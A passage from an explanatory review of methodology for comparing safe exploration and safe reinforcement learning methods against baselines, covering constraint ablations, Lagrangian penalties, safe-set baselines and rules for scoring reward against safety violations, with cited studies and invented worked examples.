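The training objective explains why. At a tolerance of 0.05, the safety term is at most −log 0.05, or about 3.0, so reducing the probability of a violation from 5% to 1% adds nothing to the score. At a tolerance of 0, the same reduction adds 1.6, and the safety term keeps rising to about 11.5, when the probability reaches a floor of 0.00001. The exploration term varies much less. If a function has a standard deviation of 1 and the measurement noise has one of 0.1, a query about which nothing is known scores on average only about 2.3 more than one whose true value is already known. A network trained at zero tolerance can therefore increase its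 score more by making a safe query even safer than by making it informative.

The same change would have a different effect on a conventional safe learner. At zero tolerance, the learner may query only settings that are certain to be safe. A Gaussian process never gives complete certainty, so the learner would reject every setting and stop. Tolerances with the same name and value can therefore have different effects in two methods, and loosening both by the same amount doesn't necessarily give the methods the same freedom.

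### Removing the constraint to measure what it costs

Researchers sometimes compare a new method with a version of it that lacks the safety constraint. This is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this in *Trajectory-wise Iterative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Auto-bidding* for software that bids for online advertising space on behalf of advertisers.

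Their software has a fixed daily budget and adjusts its bids through the day. Its return is the total value of the advertising slots it wins. To improve, it tries unusual bidding behaviour for a day, collects the results and trains a new policy on them. To limit the harm to advertisers from this experimenting, the safety constraint requires the expected return while collecting data to be at least (1 − ε) times that of a known safe policy.

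A component called SEAS enforces this limit. Before each experimental bid adjustment, SEAS estimates the value the software would win in the rest of the day if it made the adjustment and then followed a safe policy. SEAS adds this estimate to the value already won that day and, if the total is below the limit, uses the safe policy's choice instead. In an invented example, the safe policy wins a value of 500 a day and ε is 0.05, so the limit is 475. If the software has won 240 by midday, SEAS allows an adjustment when the estimate is 240 (480 in total) but rejects it when the estimate is 230 (470 in total).

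In a simulated market with 30 advertisers, Li, Zheng and colleagues collected data with and without SEAS and trained a policy on each set. The policy trained on unconstrained data earned a return of 594.25, and the one trained on SEAS data earned 572.35, so the safety constraint reduced the return by 3.7%. Their reported percentages imply a return of about 516 for the starting policy, which means SEAS kept roughly 72% of the improvement that unconstrained exploration achieved.

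This measurement is cleaner than any the booster data could provide, because both runs had the same starting policy, exploration rule and training method. It is still imprecise, because the reported spreads, about 18 for the unconstrained result and 20 for SEAS, were nearly as large as the difference between the two results. The paper calls the unconstrained result an upper bound. This is expected but not mathematically guaranteed, since a constraint can also help a learner by keeping bad behaviour out of its training data.

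SEAS works while the software is running, so switching it off during data collection doesn't change the exploring policy. It does change the bids, which become the training data for the next policy, and so it changes what that next policy learns. The 21.90 is the effect of this change in the data.

The tolerance, ε, can also be varied here. The data-collecting policy earned 20.2% less than the safe policy with ε at 0.4, 3.9% less at 0.2, and slightly more at 0.1 and below. These figures measure what advertisers lose to experimentation during data collection, whereas the 21.90 measures the loss to the policy trained afterwards, so they can't be compared directly.

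In another experiment, Li, Zheng and colleagues left out SEAS to test their exploration and training rules alone. Their exploration rule adds noise to the policy's internal parameters once a day, so the software bids high all day or low all day. Their training rule gives more weight to the days that went well. Together, these rules raised the return from 550.36 to 591.53. With ordinary noise added to each bid adjustment instead, the return was 552.13. With the new exploration rule but no extra weight on good days, it fell to 461.72.

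This experiment and the comparison with and without SEAS omit the same component, but the first tests the learning rules and the second measures how much the constraint reduces performance.

### Does a better learner stay better under a constraint?

It's natural to infer that a method which learns better without a constraint will also learn better with one. Whether it does depends on how much each method loses:

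lead with the constraint = lead without it − (new method's price of safety − baseline's price of safety).

In the earlier invented table, the new method kept a lead of 2, but it would have trailed by 3 if the safety constraint had reduced its performance by 25 instead of 20. A comparison with the constraint removed shows only the new method's lead without it. An ablation like the one with SEAS adds only a measure of how much the constraint reduces the new method's performance.

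The constraint probably affects the two methods' performance by different amounts. Consider two query rules, with invented numbers. Rule A spreads its queries widely, while rule B stays closer to earlier measurements and is better at averaging out noise. Over the full range, A's error is 0.20 from gaps between measurements plus 0.15 from noise, and B's is 0.50 plus 0.10. A therefore has the lower total error, 0.35 compared with 0.60. Now suppose that only a tenth of the range is safe, and that the errors from gaps shrink to a tenth of their size while the errors from noise stay the same. A's error becomes 0.02 plus 0.15, and B's becomes 0.05 plus 0.10. B now has the lower total error, 0.15 compared with 0.17, because A's wide coverage helps less when the range is small.

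Li, Zheng and colleagues tested the same new exploration and training rules for auto-bidding with no safety constraint, with SEAS, and with a simpler safety method that keeps every choice within a fixed distance of the safe policy's. Without a constraint, the rules improved on the starting policy by 15.16%. The improvement was 10.92% with SEAS and only 3.28% with the fixed range. The fixed range removed most of the gain by keeping the software close to familiar behaviour.

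A constraint may also hurt one method more than another because of the data it removes. The auto-bidding training rule depends on days with unusually high returns. If a constraint prevents most of those returns, the rule has little left to emphasise, while a method that learns equally from every day might lose less.

A safe method must also identify the safe region, and a run without the constraint doesn't test this ability. The new method could have an excellent query rule but a poor model of safety. With the constraint on, it would waste queries on a needlessly small safe set or break the constraint.

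The inference can fail for these reasons, but neither study measured a case in which it did. Li, Toussaint and colleagues did not give DAD or ALINE a constraint, and Li, Zheng and colleagues did not combine ordinary noise with SEAS.

The inference is much safer when the new method beats the unconstrained baseline even with its own constraint in place, as in the auto-bidding study. There, the full method with SEAS switched on substantially outperformed a version of iterative training that used ordinary noise and had no safety constraint. To catch up, the baseline would have to improve under a constraint. This can happen, as it did when a safety layer was added to plain DDPG, but constraints more often reduce performance.

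### What a constraint-off result can support

If the new method beats the baseline with its constraint removed, that result alone supports the claim that the unconstrained version learns better than the baseline on the tasks and with the number of queries tested. It can also support a claim about computing time, as it does for Li, Toussaint and colleagues. In their abstract, they claim superior performance on "unconstrained time-sensitive" tasks when they omit the safety requirement. This wording limits the claim to the right setting, but "superior" is justified mainly by speed, since the method was about as accurate as a Gaussian process.

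The result doesn't support a claim that the method is safer, that its constraint barely reduces performance, or that it would beat the same baseline if both had to be safe. If the researchers retrained the method, they should also state what else they changed, because their claim is about the retrained version.

The comparison can also be useful if the new method loses, because the other method may have a stronger learning rule and might therefore do better on the safe task if it were given a constraint. On the booster data, ALINE's error after 20 queries was 0.18 and the new method's was 0.23, so a safe version of ALINE would be a harder baseline to beat there than safe random queries.

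## Can the baseline be given the same safety constraint instead?

Researchers can usually add a safety constraint to an unconstrained baseline. An optimiser that picks settings for a machine can search only the safe set instead of the full range. A reinforcement learning agent can train with a penalty for unsafe behaviour. Almost any learner can also keep its own rule for making choices and use a filter to block the unsafe ones. All of these methods allow a comparison under the same constraint, but they don't all produce a strong baseline, because a rule designed for unrestricted search may work badly when its choices are restricted.

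### Restricting the baseline to the safe set

Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, ran max-value entropy search (MES) as a baseline with and without a safety constraint. MES is an acquisition function from ordinary Bayesian optimisation that scores each setting by how much a measurement there should reduce uncertainty about the highest value of f. Plain MES may query any setting, while MES-safe uses the same score but considers only settings in the safe set.

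Their new method, ISE-BO, also stays in the safe set but has an additional score, which measures how much a query would reveal about whether some other setting is safe. It chooses

the x in the safe set that maximises max(I_safety(x), I_optimum(x)),

where I_optimum is the MES score and I_safety is the new one. Both measure information in the same units. As an invented example, suppose a setting just outside the safe set has a 50% chance of being safe, and a measurement at the edge would leave the learner 90% sure one way or the other. That measurement is worth about 0.37 units. If the best MES score anywhere in the safe set is 0.2, ISE-BO measures at the edge and MES-safe does not. MES-safe is therefore both a constrained baseline and a version of ISE-BO with one component removed.

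Bottero and colleagues tested the methods on 50 randomly generated problems with two inputs, allowing 100 queries per run. In one experiment, the same function served as f and as the safety measurement, so better settings were also safer. In the other, the two functions were independent. In both experiments, ISE-BO achieved about the same regret as SafeOpt, an established safe optimiser from 2015 that deliberately explores the edge of its safe set. MES-safe matched both methods when the functions were the same but did very poorly when they were independent.

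The difference arises at the edge of the safe set, where a learner has to measure to find out whether the settings beyond are safe. When one function is both the objective and the safety constraint, the edge often looks like a promising place for the optimum. MES-safe then measures there in search of the optimum, and the safe set grows as a by-product. When the two functions are independent, the edge may not look promising. Suppose a machine's efficiency falls towards the right-hand edge of the safe set but recovers further out, where the best safe setting lies. MES-safe estimates almost no chance of an optimum at that edge, so it doesn't measure there and never learns that the settings beyond it are safe.

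ISE-BO and SafeOpt broke the constraint on 0.1% of queries, MES-safe on 0.4% and unconstrained MES on 37.9%. The published table labels values such as 0.379 as percentages, but they make sense only as fractions. The random functions are as likely to be below zero as above it at any setting, so an unconstrained search should make many unsafe queries, yet a rate of 0.379% would mean fewer than one in two runs. The gap between 0.1% and 0.4% is within the reported spread, so the constrained methods were about equally safe, and MES-safe had poor regret without being any safer.

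### Why the unconstrained version has negative regret

Plain MES ended with negative regret in both experiments. Regret is how far a method falls short of a reference result. Bottero and colleagues use the best reachable setting as the reference, and unconstrained MES can find better settings than that. In the earlier example, the best setting overall scored 50, the best safe one 44 and the best reachable one 37. A method that finds the 50 has a regret of 37 − 50 = −13, and one that finds the 44 has a regret of −7.

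A method can have negative regret without settling on an unsafe setting. When the same function is both f and the safety measurement, its highest point is also the safest, and MES does better because it can cross unsafe settings to reach a better safe region. When the functions are independent, the best setting overall may be unsafe. Bottero and colleagues describe their regret as based on the best safe setting evaluated so far, but their formula doesn't exclude unsafe ones. This matters because an engineer could use a safe setting that scores 44 but not an unsafe one that scores 50.

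Their experiment with a simulated rotary pendulum avoids the problem because the best safe setting was also the best overall. The learner adjusted a controller that had to keep the pendulum upright with as little movement as possible. Unconstrained MES quickly reached zero regret. ISE-BO and SafeOpt also found the optimum, while MES-safe was slower than ISE-BO. Any delay in the safe methods therefore came from having to learn under the constraint, not from a worse optimum.

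### Giving the baseline the true safe set

A baseline that is given the safe settings in advance makes it possible to separate the performance lost to the constraint itself from the performance lost to learning under it.

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, used such a baseline to test their method, SGP-UCB. It builds on GP-UCB, an unconstrained optimiser that queries the setting with the highest optimistic estimate,

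u(x) = μ(x) + √β · σ(x),

where μ is the model's prediction, σ is its uncertainty and β controls how optimistic the estimate is. SGP-UCB first samples at random from a seed set of known safe settings, to learn about safety. It then applies the GP-UCB rule within the safe set it has estimated. The oracle baseline applies the same rule within the true safe set, which the researchers give it from the start.

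The oracle still has to learn f, but not the constraint. Any shortfall of SGP-UCB relative to the oracle therefore comes from having to learn what is safe, including the early rounds spent on random sampling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unconstrained GP-UCB collects a total reward of 1,000, the oracle 850 and SGP-UCB 790. The constraint itself then reduces the reward by 150, and not knowing the safe set reduces it by another 60. Amani and colleagues did not include unconstrained GP-UCB, so their experiment measures only the loss from not knowing the safe set.

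This oracle has less information than the one in Saligrama's analysis, which has full information about the machine it is running. It also differs from the reachable optimum that Bottero and colleagues use, because the true safe set can include regions that no chain of safe steps from the seed would reach.

Amani and colleagues ran the methods for 500 rounds on sets of 100 possible actions and averaged the regret over 30 random problems. They also tested a naive version of SGP-UCB that skipped the random sampling and went straight to the GP-UCB rule. Its total regret grew almost linearly because it never expanded its safe set properly. MES-safe has the same weakness, though it uses a different acquisition function.

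The ranking of the other methods depended on the size of the seed set. With a large seed set, SGP-UCB outperformed SafeOpt-MC (a version of SafeOpt for several constraints) and StageOpt, the two-phase method that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2018. SGP-UCB performed poorly with a small seed set, and StageOpt did well with medium-sized ones. The oracle doesn't need a seed set, so it provides a fixed reference across these conditions and helps show that the changes in ranking come from how well each safe method uses its seeds.

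### Wrapping an unsafe optimiser

A filter can also supply the exploration that MES-safe and the naive GP-UCB lack. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduced GoOSE, an add-on that checks an unsafe optimiser's suggestions without changing the optimiser's rule.

GoOSE keeps two sets of settings. The pessimistic set contains those that the data already show to be safe with high probability, and the optimistic set contains those that could still turn out to be safe. The optimiser suggests a setting from the optimistic set and may evaluate it if it is also in the pessimistic set. Otherwise, GoOSE measures safety at settings in the pessimistic set that could provide information about the suggestion. It continues until the measurements show that the suggestion is safe, or that its safety can't be established to the required accuracy.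 In the latter case, GoOSE removes the suggestion from the optimistic set and the optimiser suggests another.

Suppose settings 0 to 10 are known to be safe, the safety margin can fall by at most 1 per unit, and the optimiser suggests 14. This is an invented example without measurement noise. GoOSE measures a margin of 2 at setting 10, which makes everything up to 12 safe. It then measures a margin of 2 at 12, which makes 14 safe, so the optimiser can evaluate it. If the margin at 12 were 0, GoOSE couldn't expand the safe range any further in that direction and would reject 14. In either case it makes no measurements near setting 0, because the optimiser hasn't suggested any settings there. SafeOpt and StageOpt would explore that edge too, even if the best setting were far from it.

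Turchetta and colleagues prove that, for an optimiser whose choices depend only on its data, the evaluated suggestions are the same ones it would have made if it had been given a suitable safe set at the start. The number of additional safety measurements is bounded. A wrapped optimiser therefore behaves much like Amani and colleagues' oracle, except that it needs extra measurements to learn the safe set and is limited to the settings it can reach from its seeds.

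In the experiments, Turchetta and colleagues wrapped GP-UCB in GoOSE and compared it with SafeOpt and StageOpt on 40 random functions with one input and 10 with two. They used a simpler confidence rule than the one in the proof. They counted safety measurements as well as evaluations of f, so GoOSE had no uncounted data. Its regret fell faster than that of the other two methods, and the advantage was larger with two inputs, where the safe set has a longer edge, more of which is irrelevant to the optimum.

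These results show that directing exploration towards the optimiser's suggestions saves measurements. They don't show how much the constraint worsens GP-UCB's performance, because the study has no unwrapped GP-UCB run. The study also doesn't include GP-UCB simply confined to the safe set. That baseline would have been informative because f and the safety measurement were the same function in these tests, which is the condition in which MES-safe performed well.

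### Adding an adjustable penalty

In reinforcement learning, the usual way to constrain a baseline is the Lagrangian method. It replaces the constrained problem with a single objective,

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ · (C(π) − d),

where R, C and d have the same meaning as in the constrained problem and λ, the penalty weight, can't be negative. Training looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible while λ moves to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, raising λ lowers L without end, so no such policy can be the solution. If the policy stays below the limit, the λ that minimises L is zero, and the penalty disappears.

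In practice, the algorithm repeats a short cycle. It runs the current policy for some episodes and measures the average cost. Next it updates the weight,

new λ = max(0, λ + α · (measured cost − d)),

where α is a step size. It then improves the policy on reward minus λ times cost, and the cycle begins again.

With a cost limit of 25, a step size of 0.01 and a current λ of 0.5, a measured cost of 65 raises λ by 0.01 × (65 − 25) = 0.4, to 0.9. Before this update, a shortcut that earns 0.7 extra reward but adds one unit of cost had a net value of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the agent learned to take it. After the update, its net value is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the agent learns to avoid it. If the next measured cost is 15, λ falls to 0.8.

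The Lagrangian method is easy to add to an existing algorithm, which is why PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian are common baselines. But λ rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit. Hsu, Huang and Ha (2021) note in *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* that the method ensures safety only in the long run and may allow dangerous behaviour during training. A Lagrangian baseline is therefore a reasonable match for a method designed to produce a safe final policy. It has more freedom while learning than a method that must be safe from the first episode, so researchers comparing the two need to report the baseline's violations both during and after training.

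Researchers who give the baseline the same constraint also need to check that it ended up within the limit. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the Lagrangian baselines were given the same constraint but did not satisfy it.

### Opposite verdicts in an aircraft study

*Quantum Safe-Set Bayesian Optimization for Quality Improvement in Fuselage Assembly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much the baseline's constraint can matter. The task is to close the gap between two sections of an aircraft body. Actuators push and pull on the edge of one section until it fits the other, but too much force in the wrong places can damage the composite material. Measurements of the gap are noisy, so the optimiser has to repeat them to estimate the average.

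Their method, Q-Safe BO, chooses forces from a safe set and estimates each average with a quantum algorithm. Halving the error of an average takes four times as many measurements with ordinary sampling, but only about twice as many queries with the quantum algorithm. The constrained baseline, C-Safe BO, uses the same safe-set logic with ordinary sampling, so the two methods differ mainly in how they estimate averages.

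Before turning to the aircraft, they compared the methods on an artificial function with two inputs, running each method five times. The table gives the average cumulative regret, where lower is better, and the average share of choices that broke the constraint. BO-ACL estimates where the constraint lies but may query unsafe settings to do so.

| Method | Cumulative regret | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
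| Q-Safe BO | 20.2 | 0% |
| C-Safe BO | 82.8 | 0% |
| Unconstrained optimiser | 14.4 | 39.2% |
| BO-ACL | 318.2 | 31.5% |

Against the unconstrained optimiser, Q-Safe BO loses, with a regret of 20.2 compared with 14.4. Against the constrained baseline, it wins easily. A paper with only the unconstrained optimiser as a baseline would have had to report a small loss, and the benefit of better estimation would have been invisible. (With five runs, neither gap is precise. The reported spread for C-Safe BO is 61, and for Q-Safe BO it is 27.)

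The artificial function also favours the unconstrained optimiser. It has two equally good minima, one safe and one unsafe, so a method that settles on the unsafe one has almost no regret. The reported spread of the 39.2% figure is 47.9 percentage points, about what would be expected if two runs had settled on the unsafe minimum and three on the safe one. The constraint excludes nothing better than the safe minimum, and the unconstrained optimiser's advantage is that it can search anywhere and stop at either minimum.

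In the simulated aircraft tests, both safe-set methods again had no violations. With two active actuators and the lower of two noise levels, Q-Safe BO found the best forces after about 800 queries and C-Safe BO after about 2,500. At the higher noise level, they took 4,000 and 8,000 queries. Q-Safe BO's lead was much narrower with eight actuators at the lower noise level, where the smallest gap found averaged 0.027 for Q-Safe BO and 0.032 for C-Safe BO.

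Both methods have the same safety constraint, but their budgets are equal only if one quantum query counts as one ordinary measurement. Liu and colleagues count queries this way, but they acknowledge that a standard engineering simulator can't provide the quantum access this assumes.

### The two-by-two design

The aircraft study compares an ordinary and a quantum way of estimating averages. It includes both with a safe set, but only the ordinary one without it. Adding a quantum optimiser with no constraint would complete a two-by-two design, in which researchers run both the new method and the baseline with and without the constraint.

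In the earlier invented table, which has all four results, the new method's lead shrank from 10 points to 2 when both methods had to respect the constraint. This change in the lead is the interaction:

(80 − 78) − (100 − 90) = 2 − 10 = −8.

Grouping the same numbers by method gives the same answer:

(80 − 100) − (78 − 90) = −20 + 12 = −8.

The interaction therefore also compares how much performance each method loses under the constraint, and a negative interaction means that the new method loses more. An interaction of zero would mean that both lose the same amount, so a lead measured without the constraint would stay the same size with it. A positive interaction would mean that the new method loses less than the baseline. Researchers in safe learning would often like to claim this, but none of the designs with only two results can show it.

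The interaction is harder to measure than a single lead because it contains the random error of four averages instead of two. If each average has a standard error of 2 points and the runs are independent, a lead has a standard error of about 2.8 points and the interaction has a standard error of 4. The interaction of −8 is then only two standard errors from zero. Measuring the interaction as precisely as a lead takes twice as many runs in each cell.

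The size of the interaction also depends on whether it is measured in points or proportions. Suppose the constraint reduces one method's score from 100 to 80 and another's from 50 to 40. The losses are 20 and 10 points, so the interaction is −10 points. But both methods lose a fifth of their score, so there is no interaction in proportional terms. Points suit scores that an engineer can convert into money or time, while proportions suit tasks whose scores have no natural unit.

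### A near example from robot control

Hsu and colleagues came close to this design by adding a "safety buffer" to PPO, TRPO and PPO-Lagrangian. The buffer stores actions that previously took the robot out of danger, grouped by the situation in which they worked. When the robot is in danger again, the program looks up the group for the current situation. If the policy's proposed action is in that group, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the program substitutes the stored action that earned the most reward.

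They counted failures during training on six simulated tasks, such as driving to a goal among traps or turning a pen in a robot hand without dropping it. The results for PPO fill all four cells. They are relative to the algorithm with the most failures on each task, which has a value of 1.00 and is sometimes TRPO. (The published table repeats the label "PPO+Lag" for the buffer-only column, but the text makes clear which version it must be.)

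| Task | PPO | Penalty only | Buffer only | Penalty and buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to a goal | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Push a box to a goal | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Avoid moving traps | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Push a block without toppling it | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Turn a pen | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Turn an egg | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

In the goal task, the buffer reduces failures by 0.57 without the Lagrangian penalty and by 0.41 with it, so its absolute effect is smaller when the penalty is present. Its proportional effect is about the same, since it removes 57% of failures without the penalty and 59% with it.

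The pen task is different on either scale. The buffer alone cuts failures by more than half, but adding it to the penalty doesn't reduce them further, which suggests that both mechanisms prevent largely the same failures. With moving traps, the combination has more failures than the buffer alone. Testing the buffer only on plain PPO would not have revealed this, and a reader might have expected the buffer to help a constrained algorithm just as much.

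This is only close to the comparison that interests most readers, which crosses a learning rule with a constraint. The buffer is itself a safety mechanism, so this design crosses two ways of preventing failures. The table also gives failure counts but not reward. For TRPO, Hsu and colleagues ran the penalty and the buffer separately but not together, so the set of four combinations is incomplete.

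### Is a constrained baseline a fair opponent?

Critics of equal-constraint comparisons can point out that the inventor of the rival method usually constrains the baseline and has little reason to do it well. For example, if Bottero and colleagues had used MES-safe as their only constrained baseline, ISE-BO would have looked far superior on the independent functions. But on the same problems, ISE-BO performed only about as well as SafeOpt, a method designed for safe exploration.

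That is a reason to include a purpose-built safe method, and perhaps a wrapped version of the baseline, alongside the simple version. MES-safe is still useful as an ablation because it shows that ISE-BO needs its additional score. It would be misleading only if a paper presented it as the best a constrained MES could do.

Unequal tuning can distort the comparison even when the baseline is well designed. A Lagrangian baseline has a starting λ and a step size α. If α is too small, the agent spends much of training above the limit. If α is too large, λ overshoots and the agent may stop attempting the task. SafeOpt has a parameter for how fast safety can change between settings. Bottero and colleagues found that SafeOpt was slow when this parameter was too high or too low, on a test function where the only route to the optimum passed very close to the safety threshold. ISE-BO doesn't need the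 parameter, which makes it easier to use in practice, where nobody knows the right value, but this isn't evidence that it would outperform a well-tuned SafeOpt.

Extra tuning can raise a method's reported score by chance alone. Suppose that a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points and that its settings make no difference. A researcher who tries 20 settings once each and reports the best score will, on average, report a score about 9 points higher than someone who tries one. That is more than four times the new method's 2-point lead in the invented table. Giving each method the same number of tuning runs and then measuring the chosen versions again on new runs removes this advantage.

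Amani and colleagues took steps in this direction by calculating SafeOpt's and StageOpt's parameter numerically instead of guessing it, and by using the same rule to end the first phase of StageOpt and of SGP-UCB. That phase ended when the safe region had not grown for 20 rounds, or after 100 rounds at the latest. However, they used the stricter definition of the safe set from the SafeOpt and StageOpt proofs, whereas Bottero and colleagues and Turchetta and colleagues let SafeOpt rely on the statistical model alone. Because SafeOpt is a somewhat different baseline in these papers, readers can't apply its results from one paper to another.

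Prior knowledge is the hardest thing to equalise. A safe method usually starts with a seed set, and it may receive a cost or danger signal that the baseline does not. For instance, Hsu and colleagues' buffer relies on a graded warning between 0 and 1 that rises before a failure. Plain PPO does not use this warning, so part of the buffer's advantage may come from the warning itself and not from how the buffer uses it.

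Researchers can give the baseline the same information, as Amani and colleagues did when they started every safe method from the same seed set, but the size of that set decided which method performed best. SGP-UCB's proof needs a seed set with enough variety, while SafeOpt and StageOpt can start from very little. Any single seed set therefore favours some methods over others, so a fair study compares them on several.

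Turchetta and colleagues' simulated Mars rover experiment shows how much a baseline can gain from using the rover's destination. The rover had to find a path to a known destination without driving up slopes that were too steep to be safe. To find a first path, GoOSE needed only 30% as many measurements as SMDP, an earlier safe exploration method that can't take a destination into account. SEO, a baseline that does use the destination, needed 38% as many as SMDP. Compared with SEO, GoOSE's saving in measurements shrinks from 70% to about 22%, and SEO's exploration path cost was far lower, at 0.7% of SMDP's compared with 12.7% for GoOSE.

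## How should performance and safety violations be scored together?

Even when two methods have the same constraint, they usually differ in both reward and cost. A method with more reward and less cost is better under any sensible scoring rule. More often, one method has the higher reward and the other has the lower cost, so the ranking depends on how the researchers combine the two numbers.

This example uses invented results for three policies and a cost limit of 25. Policy A comes from an unconstrained baseline and earns a reward of 100 at a cost of 60. Policy B earns 80 at a cost of 24, and policy C earns 70 at a cost of 5.

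| Scoring rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 100 | 80 | 70 | A |
| Highest reward under the limit | over the limit | 80 | 70 | B |
| Percentage cost drop per percentage reward drop | reference | 3.00 | 3.06 | C |
| Reward − 0.5 × cost | 70 | 68 | 67.5 | A |
| Reward − 1 × cost | 40 | 56 | 65 | C |

The ratios in the third row compare each policy with A. B has 60% less cost and 20% less reward, which gives 3.00. C has 91.7% less cost and 30% less reward, which gives 3.06.

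The rules give different results because they count violations differently. A limit treats every cost below 25 as equally acceptable, so C gets no credit for a cost 19 units lower than B's. A weighted sum penalizes each unit of cost equally, even when the total is already low.

A wins if the weight is below about 0.545 and C wins if it is above, so no weight makes B the winner. An agent that ran A in 35% of its episodes and C in the rest would have an average cost of about 24 and an average reward of 80.5, slightly more than B earns. It would therefore also beat B under the limit, despite a cost of 60 in the episodes where it ran A. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether harm adds up across episodes, as wear on a machine does, or a single bad episode is a disaster.

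The simplest remedy is to report reward and cost separately, so readers can apply their own rule. This ranks two policies only when one dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. None of the three policies here dominates another.

### The highest reward under the limit

The scoring rule closest to the constrained problem excludes every method that exceeds the cost limit and ranks the rest by reward. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, used this rule to compare seven safe reinforcement learning algorithms and unconstrained PPO. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, and the winner in each of the 24 combinations is the method with the highest reward among those whose cost is below 25.

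Tomilin and colleagues report both how many contests each algorithm won and how often it exceeded the cost limit. P3O, which increases its penalty on cost while the policy is over the limit, won eight contests, more than any other method, but exceeded the limit in 29% of all contests. PPO-Lagrangian won only two but stayed within the limit in 96%. Which algorithm looks best depends on whether the reader cares more about wins or about staying within the limit.

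Under this rule, a tiny difference in cost can decide which method wins. On the easiest version of a task where a simple robot drives to a series of goals, FOCOPS earned a reward of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. PPO-Lagrangian won because FOCOPS was 0.1 over the limit of 25. The 95% confidence intervals on this task were about ±5% of the average, or more than 1 unit for a cost of 25, so the data can't show which method was really under the limit.

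Such near misses are common because many safe algorithms aim for the limit. A Lagrangian method's cost, for instance, tends to settle close to it, sometimes just above. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) trained PPO-Lagrangian on the true cost as a reference for methods that had to learn the constraint from human judgements. The average cost of this "oracle" was slightly over the limit in three of six robot tasks (20.70 against a limit of 20 in one), so a strict cutoff would disqualify it in those three. Researchers can avoid this by announcing a tolerance before they see the results, or by disqualifying a method only if its cost exceeds the limit by more than random error could explain.

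DSRL, a 2023 benchmark for safe reinforcement learning from recorded data, puts reward and cost on common scales so that readers can compare tasks:

normalised reward = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

normalised cost = C / d

Here R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task, and a policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1. In the example, A, B and C have normalised costs of 2.4, 0.96 and 0.2. Normalised cost shows how far a policy is from its limit, but averaging it over tasks can hide a failure. A method with a normalised cost of 0.2 on one task and 1.6 on another averages 0.9, which looks safe even though the method broke the limit on the second task.

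### Counting reward only in safe episodes

An average limit is the wrong standard if a single violation is a disaster. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, developed a training method for such cases and scored it with two measures that don't depend on a cost limit:

safe reward = the average over all episodes of (return if the episode's cost is zero, otherwise 0)

safety probability = the share of episodes whose cost is zero

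Suppose a policy earns a reward of 10 in each of ten episodes but breaks the constraint in three of them. Its safety probability is 0.7, and its safe reward is 7 because the average counts the unsafe episodes as zeros. If the researchers left out the unsafe episodes, a policy that was safe in only one episode out of ten could still score 10.

Average reward and average cost are not enough to calculate these measures. Suppose policy C earns 70 in every episode and has an average cost of 5. If that average comes from one episode in ten with a cost of 50, its safe reward is 63. If every episode has a cost of 5, its safe reward is 0.

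Wagner and colleagues tested their method on tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. On the harder version of a task where a robot drives to a goal among hazards, the results for their method and FOCOPS were as follows:

| | Reward | Cost | Safe reward | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 1.6 | 0.68 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 2.2 | 0.34 |

FOCOPS earned 2.7 times as much raw reward, but only about 1.4 times as much safe reward. It broke the constraint in two thirds of its episodes, but earned so much in the others that it still led on safe reward. Wagner and colleagues don't name it the winner because they consider only methods that are safe in at least half of their episodes. That cutoff is reasonable, but the result depends on it, since FOCOPS would have won with a cutoff of 30%.

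SB-TRPO's average cost of 18 would satisfy a limit of 25, although about a third of its episodes contained a violation.

Safe reward can also be misleading when returns are negative, because replacing a negative return with zero raises the average. On the same task, an algorithm called C-TRPO had a raw reward of −2.5 and a safe reward of −2.2. A policy with negative returns can therefore raise its safe reward by breaking the constraint more often. Reporting the safety probability next to the safe reward makes these violations visible.

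### Cost reduction for each unit of reward lost

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* uses the ratio from the third row of the example to compare SafeQIL with other methods. The reference is unconstrained SAC:

cost drop = (SAC's cost − method's cost) / SAC's cost

reward drop = (SAC's reward − method's reward) / SAC's reward

ratio = cost drop / reward drop

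A ratio of 2 means the method reduced cost by 2% for each 1% of reward it gave up. The ratio is useful if nobody has set a limit on cost, but a high ratio doesn't mean a method is safe. In a task where a simulated car pushes a block to a goal, SafeQIL cut SAC's cost by 77%, from 245 to 57, and had a ratio of 0.54. One version of ICRL, a rival method, cut cost by only 27%, to 179, but had a ratio of 1.16 because it gave up little reward. SAC-GAIL, an imitation learning method, had the best ratio, 1.30, and cut cost by 64%. Only SafeQIL and one other method, which had a much lower reward, got the cost below 60, and both had poor ratios.

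The ratio stops working if a method earns more reward than the reference. The person who demonstrated the car task for the learning algorithms earned 7.46 without any violations, while SAC, the reference, earned 1.50. The demonstrator's reward drop is therefore about −397%, and the ratio is −0.25, lower than every algorithm's, even though the demonstrator beat all of them on both reward and cost. The same would happen to RCPO in the box-pushing task where it earned 5.3 times as much as PPO.

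Ratios from different tasks aren't comparable either. Adding 10 points to every reward in the car task wouldn't change how the methods behave or rank, but it would raise SafeQIL's ratio from 0.54 to about 4.2. Percentages of reward only make sense if zero reward has a natural meaning, such as no work done.

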